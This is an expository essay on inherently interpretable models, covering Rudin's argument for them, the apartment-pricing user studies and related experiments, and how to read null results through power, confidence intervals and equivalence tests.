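# What Null User-Study Results Mean for the Case for Inherently Interpretable Models

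## Inherently interpretable models and the case for them

An inherently interpretable model, or transparent model, is a predictive model that lets a person read the full rule it uses to turn inputs into predictions. The rule might be a few if-then statements, a table of points or a set of curves. Many researchers want courts, hospitals and lenders to use such models for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. However, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested a small transparent model in experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They found that people who could read the model were better at predicting its output but no better at following it when it was right, and that transparency sometimes made people worse at catching its large mistakes.

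### Transparent models, black boxes and explanations

A black box is the opposite of a transparent model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin uses the term for two kinds of function: those too complicated for anyone to follow and those their owners keep secret. Deep neural networks are the usual example of the first kind, and publishing one would not make it less complicated. The standard example of the second is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its documentation suggests that outsiders could read the formula fairly easily if the company published it.

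A post hoc explanation is a separate account of a black-box model's prediction, produced after training and only approximately true to the model. LIME, a widely used method, fits a small linear model to the black box's behaviour around one case and reports the linear model's weights as the reasons for that prediction. The reader therefore has to deal with a second model in addition to the one that made the prediction.

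There is no general definition of "simple enough to read". Rudin leaves it to each field to define, but suggests a simple test in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), which is that the model should fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. For tabular data, where each column (age, blood pressure, prior arrests) means something by itself, the main forms of interpretable model are these.

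A rule list is a chain of if-then statements. The reader goes down the list, stops at the first rule whose condition holds, and takes that rule's prediction. If no condition holds, the reader takes the default prediction at the bottom.

To use a point score, the reader adds a few whole numbers. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that screens for obstructive sleep apnoea. It gives 4 points for being 60 or over, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 for an index of at least 40, and −6 for being female. Anyone who scores above 1 should have a diagnostic test. A woman of 62 with hypertension and an index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so she should be tested. Without hypertension, she would score 0 and would not be sent for the test.

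A point score is a special case of a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. The weights in a linear model can be any numbers, including ones like 53.2 and −61.8 that are hard to add at a bedside.

A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$. The link function $g$ puts the expected outcome on a scale where contributions add up; for a yes-or-no outcome, that scale is usually the log odds. Because the terms only add, an analyst can plot each curve separately and see everything its feature contributes. If every curve is a straight line, the GAM is a linear model. A linear model forces the risk of re-arrest to change at a constant rate with age, for example, while a GAM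 lets it fall through early adulthood and then level off.

### A rule list at work

Rudin's 2018 paper prints a rule list that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe the algorithm that found it, CORELS, and the data it came from, on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The whole model is four lines long:

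1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS found this list by search, though it looks like something a probation officer might jot down. The search minimises the share of people the list misclassifies plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

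Two invented defendants show how the lines apply. Daniel is 22 and has two prior offences. He is too old for line 1, but line 2 applies because he is between 21 and 23 and has two priors. The prediction is arrest, and the reader stops there. Maria is 35 and has three prior offences. Line 1 doesn't apply because of her age and sex, and line 2 doesn't apply because of her age. Line 3 requires more than three priors, so it doesn't apply either. She gets the default prediction, which is no arrest.

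The reader can also see what would change these results. One more offence would reverse Maria's prediction. Daniel's will change in the opposite direction when he turns 24, if his record stays the same.

The examples of Daniel and Maria don't show some features of the list. It predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with a clean record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with a clean record. It also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Angelino and colleagues themselves warn that such lists are "predictive only" and cannot settle policy, because they do not describe causes or account for the different consequences of a false alarm and a miss.

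### Rudin's argument

Rudin's case for using models like this one, in place of black boxes with explanations attached, comes down to four premises.

1. Faithfulness: post hoc explanations do not give a true account of what the black box computes.
2. Accuracy: on tabular data, a transparent model is often as accurate as a black box.
3. Fault-finding: people can find faults in a transparent model that they would miss in a black box.
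4. Stakes: where a decision can cost someone their liberty or health, an undetected fault costs more than the extra work of building a transparent model.

It follows that organisations should use transparent models for high-stakes decisions wherever they can, and that anyone who prefers a black box should have to show that no transparent model performs as well.

Rudin's argument for the faithfulness premise is almost purely logical. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Even an explanation that matches the model's outputs can misdescribe how the model produces them. Age and criminal history correlate with race in American data, so an explainer could reproduce a re-arrest model's predictions with a rule about race even though the model never uses race.

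But the logic shows only that some error exists, not how much. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) measured the error in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* by running the explainers on a transparent model, where the true ranking of the features is known. LIME's ten strongest features overlapped with the true ten at 0.45 on the Jaccard index (items on both lists divided by items on either). The paper describes this as getting roughly half of them wrong, but an index of 0.45 means about four in ten were wrong. KernelSHAP, which divides a prediction into shares for each feature, produced a ranking that correlated with the true one at 0.87 given 500 samples, against about 0.63 for LIME at any number of samples. LIME is designed to explain single predictions, so ranking features across a whole model is a hard test for it.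 The premise therefore holds, but its strength depends on the explainer. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) attributes the remaining gap to limited access, because a method that can only query a model from outside cannot examine its internal workings, however well the method is engineered.

This premise concerns people on both sides of the system. A defendant may receive a false reason, and an inspector may rely on one.

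The accuracy premise concerns people who build, buy or regulate models, since a judge or nurse who receives a score does not choose the model that produced it. Rudin's 2025 paper limits this premise to problems with noisy outcomes, such as re-arrest or illness, and acknowledges that complex neural networks dominate in images and language.

The argument makes two claims about finding faults that are easy to confuse. The first is about the people who build and check models. Rudin came to this claim through work on New York City's power grid, where a team was predicting manhole fires and explosions from records that went back to the nineteenth century. The competing algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. However, readable models let the power engineers comment on what they saw, and their comments exposed errors in the data. Correcting those errors improved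 the predictions by much more.

Weld and Bansal (2018) give a similar example from medicine in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*. Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM to predict death from pneumonia, and its curve for asthma showed a lower predicted risk for patients who had the condition. Any physician would expect the reverse. The likely reason was that asthma patients had received prompt and aggressive treatment and so had died less often. Testing accuracy on held-out records could not have revealed the problem, because the pattern was true of those records too. The pattern would have become dangerous only once a hospital used the model to decide who needed treatment.

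The other claim about finding faults concerns people using a single prediction. COMPAS does not take account of how serious the current charge is, and judges are supposed to consider that themselves. Rudin thinks many may not know this, and argues that with a transparent model a judge "could see directly" that the charge was missing. Rudin and colleagues likewise write that black boxes turn computer-aided medical decisions into automated ones, because physicians cannot follow the reasoning. They add that a transparent model may well lead to distrust, but that it lets users decide whether to trust it. Still, these are claims about what judges and doctors will manage to do when they make a decision, so defenders of transparent models cannot say that users were never promised a benefit.

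The stakes premise is meant for whoever chooses the kind of model, although a fault harms the prisoner or patient. The premise also limits the argument. Rudin and colleagues accept that transparent models are not needed for advertising or for tasks where a person can easily check the result, such as outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) repeats Rudin's view of where the burden of proof lies and emphasises the people who inspect models. Its table matching methods to audiences assigns interpretable models to the regulator, the auditor and the affected person, but not to the judge or doctor who acts on the prediction.

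### Four things people do with a model

"Interpretable" had already caused trouble before Rudin's paper. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept using the word without saying what they meant, and split transparency into three properties:

- Simulatability: a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every step to a prediction in reasonable time.
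- Decomposability: each input, weight and calculation makes sense by itself.
- Algorithmic transparency: the training procedure is well understood, for instance because someone can prove that it settles on a single solution.

Researchers still use the scheme, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its candidate models by it. An ordinary model can have some of the properties without others. The pneumonia model had 56 components, too many for anyone to add up in their head, but a doctor can read its asthma curve in a few seconds. For this reason, Weld and Bansal prefer a looser standard, which is whether a person can predict how a change in one input would change the output. Anyone who can simulate a model can do this, but so can many people who can't simulate it.

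A model's transparency depends as much on its size as on its form. Lipton points out that a compact neural network may be more transparent than an unwieldy rule list or a very deep decision tree. Decomposability can also make a model seem easier to understand than it is. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, so a weight that seems intuitive may only reflect which features were selected.

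All of these are properties of models. What people accomplish with a model is a separate matter, and it divides into four tasks.

| Task | What the person does | With the re-arrest list |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating | Works out from the inputs what the model will predict | A clerk works out that Maria's result is "no arrest" |
| Following | Goes along with the prediction when it is right | A judge who would have guessed wrongly about Maria accepts the result |
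| Correcting | Departs from the prediction when it is wrong | A judge who knows of a credible threat that the list omits overrides the result |
| Auditing | Examines the whole model for faults, with no single case in view | An official asks why a clean record makes no difference for men of 18 to 20 |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured simulating, following and correcting separately. Participants guessed what price a model would predict for a New York apartment, saw its prediction, then gave their own price. The distance between the guess and the prediction measured simulation. The distance between the participant's own price and the prediction measured following on ordinary apartments, where a small distance was good because the model was more accurate than the participants. The same distance measured correcting on two odd apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, where a large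 distance was good because the model's price was far too high. A display that merely made people stick closer to the model would therefore score well on following and badly on correcting.

There is no strong reason to expect people who can simulate a model to be good at judging when to follow or correct it. Simulating a model requires knowing its rule, but that judgment requires knowing where the rule goes wrong and whether one would do any better there. A clerk can apply the re-arrest list perfectly without knowing whether "no arrest" is correct for Maria. Lipton makes a similar point about trust: if a model errs only where people also err, nothing is lost by handing over control, but if it errs where people are usually right, supervision is worth keeping. Success at simulation may not even show a grasp of the rule. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that participants can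 predict well by learning to associate certain shapes with certain outputs.

Auditing a model also requires different knowledge from making individual predictions. The doctor who objected to the asthma curve needed to know about asthma but did not need to compute any patient's risk. An auditor can spend an afternoon on one curve, and a repair then applies to every later patient, whereas a judge who corrects a prediction affects only that case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator, a data scientist looking for bugs and a manager making a decision may each need something different from a model. They recruited laypeople online and did not ask them to audit a model.

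## What the user studies found

Rudin and others expect transparency to help the person who acts on a prediction as well as the person who checks the model. The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues directly test that expectation, because they changed how the model was presented to people without changing its predictions. The final version of the paper appeared in 2021 with four experiments, and the researchers registered their hypotheses before each one.

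### The apartment experiments

Participants priced apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. All saw the same eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. A linear model supplied a predicted price. The researchers varied whether the model appeared to use two features (bathrooms and square footage) or all eight, and whether the screen showed its coefficients.

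The two-feature model is short enough to write out. Its published predictions imply this formula, in dollars:

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

The two-feature model predicted a price of $1,015,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million. The eight-feature model kept the same constant and the same weights for those two features, and added six more. The researchers chose apartments for the main comparisons on which the two models' rounded predictions agreed, so everyone saw the same predicted price and any difference in behaviour had to come from the display. The "black box" was the same linear regression with its coefficients hidden. It was therefore a black box of Rudin's secret kind, though participants had no way of knowing that the model was simple.

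The first experiment had 1,250 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. About 250 people saw each of the four displays, and another 252 had no model. All participants practised on ten apartments, learning the true price each time, and then priced twelve more. Those who had a model guessed its prediction before giving their own price. Everyone earned $2.50 regardless of accuracy.

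The last two apartments were unusual. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000, and the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it at about $1.5 million because the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how little space is left for other rooms.

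People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients simulated it much better than everyone else (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). Average simulation error differed by as much as $129,000 between displays. But visible coefficients did not help by themselves, since people who saw all eight simulated the model worse than the other three groups taken together, two of which saw no coefficients. The eight-feature model has only eight weights and a constant, so it would easily pass Rudin's test of fitting on an index card.

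Better simulation did not lead to better use of the model. On the ten ordinary apartments, people with the clear two-feature model deviated from its predictions about as much as people with the eight-feature black box did from theirs (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). Staying closer would have made them more accurate. Having any model helped a lot compared with having none, but the choice of display made little difference to accuracy. Average errors varied by at most $16,000 between displays, or roughly 1 per cent of the average price.

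For the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw coefficients gave estimates closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not (p = 0.003). Those with the clear two-feature model estimated $1.48 million on average, almost exactly what the model predicted. For the two-bathroom apartment, distance from the model's price did not differ significantly between displays, but people who saw coefficients made larger errors about the true price, and people with no model did best.

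The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten, because New York prices are strange to most Americans. The results were nearly the same. The clear two-feature model was again the easiest to simulate, people followed it no more closely (p = 0.626), and people who saw coefficients did worse at correcting the three-bathroom price (p < 0.001).

For the third experiment, with 1,000 participants, the researchers changed the measure. Someone whose final price is close to the model's may have moved towards the model, or may have agreed with it from the start. Weight of advice separates these cases:

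$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's price estimate before seeing the model's prediction, $m$ is that prediction, and $u_2$ is the person's final estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.0 million and moves to $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

Weight of advice requires a first price that the model has not influenced. In a small preliminary experiment, people with the clear two-feature model began giving first prices close to the model's before they saw its prediction, probably because they had learned the coefficients from earlier apartments. In the full experiment, participants therefore priced all twelve apartments before they saw the model. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box (p = 0.205). The harm found earlier also did not recur,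 as people who saw coefficients corrected the three-bathroom price about as well as people who did not (p = 0.847).

The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, was designed to find the reason. It used only the two-feature model and dropped the step in which people guessed the prediction. Half of the participants saw a red message above each odd apartment that pointed out its unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to consider it. Without the message, the harm appeared again, both for the original three-bathroom apartment and for an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet (p < 0.001 for each). With the message, people corrected the model more, and the difference between the clear model and the black box was no longer significant for either apartment (p = 0.996 and p = 0.101).

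| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Following ordinary predictions | Correcting the three-bathroom price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | No significant difference | Worse with visible coefficients |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | No significant difference | Worse with visible coefficients |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own price before seeing the model | No significant difference | No significant difference |
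| 4 | 800 | No guessing step; warning for half | Not tested | Worse with visible coefficients, except after a warning |

### A missing benefit and a separate harm

These experiments produced two results, which people often cite as one. The first is a null result. In three experiments, people did not follow the clear two-feature model significantly more closely than the eight-feature black box. The second is a finding of harm, since people who saw coefficients corrected a large mistake less. A defender of transparent models could accept both results, or dispute either one without disputing the other.

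The null result comes from ten ordinary apartments and three samples of people, which is a fairly broad base. However, the registered comparison sets a clear model with two features against a black box with eight, so it changes both transparency and the number of features. The appendix of the 2021 paper includes tests that separate these effects, with mixed results. In the first experiment, people who saw coefficients deviated further from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). In the third, they stayed closer to them (p = 0.041) and gave the model's advice more weight (p = 0.0013), with an average of 0.64 for both clear models against 0.55 for the two-feature black box. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues do not discuss this last effect in their main text. They had not registered these tests as hypotheses, and the effects point in opposite directions, so the tests don't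 establish the benefit that the researchers expected, but they do make it hard to maintain that visible coefficients have no influence on how closely people follow a model. The order of the steps may have affected the results, since people in the third experiment committed to a price before they saw any model.

The harm appeared in three of the four experiments, but the evidence for it comes from only three apartments, one real and two invented. The model overpriced all three for the same reason, its large weight on bathrooms. The experiments did not test whether visible coefficients would also make people worse at noticing a price that is far too low, or a mistake caused by a feature the model leaves out.

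That last kind of mistake is common in practice. Psychologists call it the broken leg problem, after a model that predicts well how often someone goes to the cinema but that anyone should ignore after learning the person has just broken a leg. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list published models whose users have information the model doesn't use, including a five-input score for sleep apnoea whose users also have the patient's records and can interview the patient. A doctor who overrides that score draws on medical knowledge, while the participants were laypeople paid a fixed fee to judge apartments from a table of numbers.

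### Overload and anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes for the harm. The first is information overload. The coefficients distract the reader from the facts about the apartment, so the reader may not notice that it has one bedroom but three bathrooms.

The other is anchoring, people's tendency to stay near a number they can already see. In the first two experiments, participants could see their own guess at the model's prediction while they set their final price. Someone who knew the formula would have guessed about $1.5 million for the three-bathroom apartment, so their guess and the model's price on the screen would have been about the same. People who could not see the formula seem to have assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. They guessed lower, and that guess stayed on the screen beside the model's price.

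Anchoring on the guess explains why the harm disappeared in the third experiment, where everyone saw their own earlier price instead. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the harm returned in the fourth experiment, where nobody made a guess. The researchers think the warning's effect supports the overload explanation, since someone who has overlooked the number of bathrooms will notice it after seeing the red warning message.

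If information overload were the problem, however, eight coefficients should do more harm than two. Yet in the first two experiments, the people who saw the clear two-feature model priced the three-bathroom apartment closest to the model's price. The fourth experiment used only that model, so it could not test whether more coefficients make things worse. The warning also doesn't single out overload as the cause. It told people to take the odd layout into account, and anyone who did so would move away from the model's price, whatever had kept them near it before.

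Another possible cause is that a visible formula makes a price look justified, because the reader can see where every dollar comes from. The evidence for this is weak. In the first experiment, people with the clear two-feature model reported more confidence in its predictions than people with the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The difference was not significant in the second experiment. The researchers did not interview participants or ask them to think aloud, so the cause remains unknown.

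Each explanation points to a different remedy. If overload is the cause, an interface could hide the coefficients until someone asks for them. Having people write down their own estimate first would help more if the cause is anchoring. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose both, along with a second model that would flag unusual cases. Such a model could flag a tiny apartment with three bathrooms, but it could not flag a threat for a judge if nobody had entered the threat in the data.

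### School and property workers

People paid a few dollars to price apartments may not be representative of people who use models at work. For *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues recruited 168 school workers and 168 people who worked in property rental and leasing. The school workers saw models that predicted whether a Portuguese student would fail the final year of secondary school. The property workers saw models that predicted whether a house in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000.

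Two of the four displays were transparent, one showing a decision tree with its diagram and the other a linear regression with its formula. The other two used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees and is too large to read. Only one of these came with explanations from SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP. Each participant worked with one transparent model and one black box, in random order.

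All four displays also ranked the features by overall importance to the model, so the black-box groups knew quite a lot about their model. The study therefore tests what a tree diagram or a formula adds to a ranking, rather than how a readable model compares with a bare prediction.

Participants predicted the model's output for a particular student or house and named the model's most important feature. Neither task involved making a decision about the student or house, so the study measured simulation and a related kind of understanding, but not whether participants followed or corrected the model.

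On average, the transparent models and the black boxes did not differ significantly on either task, in education or in housing. The p-values were 0.296 for predicting the output in both fields, and 0.087 and 0.108 for naming the most important feature. Individual models did differ. In housing, participants predicted the tree's output better than the linear regression's (p = 0.002) and better than that of the forest without SHAP (p < 0.001). They predicted the output of the forest with SHAP about as well as the tree's. The tree's advantage over the forest without SHAP, a black box, did not show up in the average because participants did badly with the linear regression, the other transparent model.

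The tree did worst when participants had to name its most important feature. Many chose the feature at the root, where the tree makes its first split, or one from the bottom of the diagram, even though the display ranked the features correctly. The problem was mostly in housing. Of the 76 people who saw the tree there, 30 chose the size of the living area, 24 the size of the house above ground and 20 the grade of the house. Of the 84 who saw the linear regression, 71 chose the grade of the house. In education, 65 of the 83 people who saw the tree chose the first-year grade, as did nearly everyone who saw the other models.

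The root of a tree is not always its most important feature. The usual measures of importance add up a feature's contribution at every split where it appears, so a feature used several times lower down can overtake the root. Choosing the root is still an understandable mistake, because every case passes through that split first. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the question was also confusing. Participants saw one student or house and were then asked which feature mattered most to the model overall. Some answered for the single case, and they may have read the diagram correctly but misunderstood the question.

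Participants also rated how well they understood each model and how confusing they found it. People in both fields rated the transparent models as significantly more confusing (p = 0.004 in education and p < 0.001 in housing), and the property workers also felt that they understood these models less well (p = 0.014). Bell and colleagues nevertheless summarise their results as no difference on any of the four measures. About a third of all ratings counted as "confused", and among the school workers, confused participants were generally worse at predicting the output. The exception was the forest without SHAP, perhaps because the screen showed less that could confuse them.

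Bell and colleagues attribute this to information overload, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did for the apartments. The explanation fits better here, because the display with the least information did well even with people who said they were confused. But the comparison is still between people grouped by their own ratings, and someone who struggles with a task is likely to report confusion whatever caused the struggle.

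### Which transparent models people can simulate

Smaller studies have sometimes favoured transparent models. *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2019) includes a survey of 35 university students, who worked out the outputs of tree-based models more accurately than those of neural networks. A neural network is hard to follow even when all its numbers are shown. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes a user study in which people worked through a neural network by simple arithmetic, with one page for each layer. Studies of this kind test the effect of a model's complexity, whereas the apartment experiments tested the effect of hiding its workings, so their results need not agree.

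Results also vary among transparent models, since some kinds of complexity slow readers down much more than others. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules. Participants used the rules to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so they couldn't rely on what they knew about food or illness. The researchers varied the size of the rule set, the number of new concepts in it, and how often the relevant terms appeared. A new concept is a group of conditions that the rules treat as a unit. For example, a doctor might define "run-down" as "tired and pale" and then write rules about run-down patients.

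Each new concept added about six seconds to people's answer times, while each extra rule added about one second. Repeated terms had no significant effect. Giving a concept a name and defining it separately made people slower than spelling it out inside the rule, by about 13 seconds with medicines and 8 with meals. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a name gives the reader less to hold in memory. Perhaps looking up the definition took more time than the shorter rule saved.

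None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, possibly because the instructions put accuracy before speed. The participants were also an unusually capable group, since Lage and colleagues kept only 367 of their 900 recruits and excluded most of the others for failing the practice questions. The study had no black-box condition, so it can guide the design of a rule set but cannot show that people are better off with a rule set than with a black box.

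Lage and colleagues asked people whether a recommendation's correctness would change if one symptom were different. People took between 9 and 21 seconds longer to answer this than to do plain simulation, and they made more mistakes. This suggests that Weld and Bansal's looser standard, predicting the effect of a change in one input, is harder to meet than it sounds. Such predictions may well be easier with a GAM, where a reader could look along a curve for the answer, than with rules, where the reader has to run the model twice and compare the results.

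Even two forms of the same transparent model can lead people to behave differently. In *What do we even know about interpretability?* (2024), Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people one model as a point score and as a logical rule made of "and" conditions joined by "or". For example, a score might give one point for each of three symptoms and flag any patient with two points. A logical rule that flags anyone with the first and second symptoms, or the first and third, or the second and third, gives the same result for every patient.

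People relied more on the point score, and they made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced the whole numbers with awkward decimals, people treated the score much as they treated the logical rule. This is uncomfortable for advocates of point scores, who value whole numbers because people can add them easily. One such advocate is Ustun, who worked with Rudin to develop a method for building medical scores with small whole-number weights. The study suggests that an easy sum can encourage people to trust the answer too much, and that the label "transparent" is too coarse to predict how people will use a model.

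### Explanations and decisions

Researchers have run many more experiments on post hoc explanations than on transparent models. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, ran one of the clearer ones, with 300 participants from Mechanical Turk. Half judged whether people in census records had a high income, and half whether defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend. Within each half, a third had no help, a third saw an AI prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was an "anchor", a short rule about some features of a case that almost always leads the black box to the same prediction, whatever the other features are.

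Each participant judged 50 cases. On the census records, seeing the AI's prediction improved people's accuracy, but adding the explanation made no further significant difference (p = 0.28). On the COMPAS cases, neither the prediction nor the explanation made a significant difference. The AI was right about 84 per cent of the time on the census records but only 69 per cent on the COMPAS cases, so people had less to gain from following it on the COMPAS cases.

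People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, which shows some ability to tell the difference. The explanation did not significantly improve that ability. Only 14 of the 200 people who had AI help were more accurate than the AI, and 10 of those 14 had seen COMPAS predictions without an explanation.

The design also shows how easily a study can credit an explanation with a benefit that comes from the prediction. On the census records, people with an explanation clearly outperformed people with no help. Researchers comparing only those two groups would have concluded that explanations improve decisions. Alufaisan and colleagues avoided this mistake by including a group that saw only the prediction.

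In the apartment experiments, people saw the exact coefficients that produced the price, and they still did not follow the model more closely when it was right. Advocates of transparent models can argue that post hoc explanations fail to help because they are only approximately true. The experiments count against that argument, at least for laypeople, because removing the inaccuracy was not enough, though inaccuracy may still make explanations worse.

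*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people and found a similar gap between how people feel about explanations and how they perform. Explanations generally made people feel that they understood a model better, but the effects were mixed for trust and for measured understanding, such as how well people could predict the model's output. Even the feeling of understanding is not guaranteed, since the school and property workers found the transparent models more confusing.

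The largest quantitative synthesis covers the broader question of whether people and AI together do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Some accounts mistakenly give 370 as the number of studies. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and the combination tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI alone. Whether the AI came with an explanation made no significant difference.

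The benchmark in that analysis is demanding. A person who improves a great deal with AI help still counts as a loss if the AI alone would have done better. This happened with the ordinary apartments, where people with a model were far more accurate than people without one but less accurate than the model alone.

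## What a null result can and cannot show

In the apartment experiments, people did not follow the clear two-feature model significantly more closely than the eight-feature black box. Visible coefficients may have had no effect large enough to matter, or they may have had a useful effect that the experiments were too imprecise to detect. We can't tell which from a p-value alone.

### Significance and power

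Two groups of people almost never behave identically, even when researchers treat them identically. The standard error of a difference measures how much that difference would typically vary if the researchers repeated the study with new participants. Dividing the observed difference by its standard error gives the t statistic. For example, a difference of $30,000 with a standard error of $10,000 has a t of 3.

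The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true difference were exactly zero. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05, which in a large study means a t above 1.96 or below -1.96. In the first apartment experiment, t was 0.67 and p was 0.5. If the display made no difference, about half of all repetitions would produce a gap at least this large. This does not mean there is a 50 per cent chance that the display made no difference. A small real effect would often produce a p-value of about 0.5 too.

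Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. A study with 80 per cent power to detect a $50,000 difference would miss a real difference of that size one time in five. It would miss a real $20,000 difference about four times in five. A null result from a low-power study is therefore weak evidence for or against a real difference.

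*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023), a review of user studies, found that 111 of 126 quantitative studies reported no power analysis, the calculation of how large an effect a sample can detect. Readers can still calculate which effects a study rules out if the researchers publish their averages and test statistics.

### What the first apartment experiment excludes

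A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Researchers calculate it by a method that would capture the true difference in 95 per cent of repeated studies. In a large study, it is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. An interval is more informative than a p-value because it shows which other differences the study has ruled out, as well as whether it has ruled out zero.

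Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a small pilot study to choose the sample size for their first experiment. They aimed for 80 per cent power to detect a difference of at least $50,000 in how far people's prices were from the model's. That power requires a standard error of roughly $18,000, which is the $50,000 difference divided by about 2.8. With a t of 0.67, the estimated difference would be about $12,000, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −$23,000 to +$47,000.

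But those figures describe the plan, and the experiment turned out to be about three times as precise. On ordinary apartments, people with the clear two-feature model were $155,000 from its predictions on average, and people with the eight-feature black box were $151,000 away. The difference is $4,000, and dividing it by the t of 0.67 gives a standard error of about $6,000. The interval, in dollars, is therefore:

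$$4{,}000 \pm 1.96 \times 6{,}000 \approx -8{,}000 \text{ to } +16{,}000$$

This is approximate because the published averages are rounded to the nearest thousand. At worst, rounding could widen the interval to about −$10,000 to +$20,000.

A positive difference means that people with the clear model stayed further from its predictions, so a benefit would appear as a negative difference. The experiment therefore excludes a benefit much larger than $10,000, which is less than 1 per cent of the average price of $1.2 million and about 7 per cent of the average distance from the model. The result is consistent with a benefit of $5,000, no effect, or a modest tendency to follow the clear model less.

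The third experiment is compatible with a larger benefit. People with the clear model were slightly closer to its predictions than people with the black box (t = −0.87). If the standard error was similar to the first experiment's, after adjusting for the smaller groups, the interval would include a benefit of up to about $20,000. These participants had committed to their own price before they saw the model, so the two experiments may not estimate the same effect.

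These intervals also describe only how much the result might change if different people priced the same ten apartments. Recruiting another thousand participants would narrow the intervals but would not show how people would price other apartments.

### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test checks whether an effect is too small to matter. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a plain-language introduction to the method, gives the example of checking that a new, cheaper drug is neither worse nor better than the existing one. In an ordinary test, researchers assume there is no effect and look for evidence against that assumption, whereas in an equivalence test they assume the effect is at least as large as some margin and look for evidence that it is smaller.

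The standard procedure consists of two one-sided tests. Suppose that a difference of less than $20,000 in either direction would not matter. One test asks whether the true difference is above −$20,000, and the other asks whether it is below +$20,000. With the figures from the first experiment, the two t statistics are:

$$\frac{4{,}000 + 20{,}000}{6{,}000} = 4.0 \qquad\qquad \frac{4{,}000 - 20{,}000}{6{,}000} \approx -2.7$$

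A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level needs a t statistic of at least about 1.65 in the right direction. Both tests pass, so the two displays count as equivalent by this standard. With a stricter margin of $10,000, the t statistics are about 2.3 and −1.0, so the second test fails. This means we can't rule out that the clear model leads people to follow it less closely by $10,000 or more, but the first test is still evidence against a benefit of $10,000.

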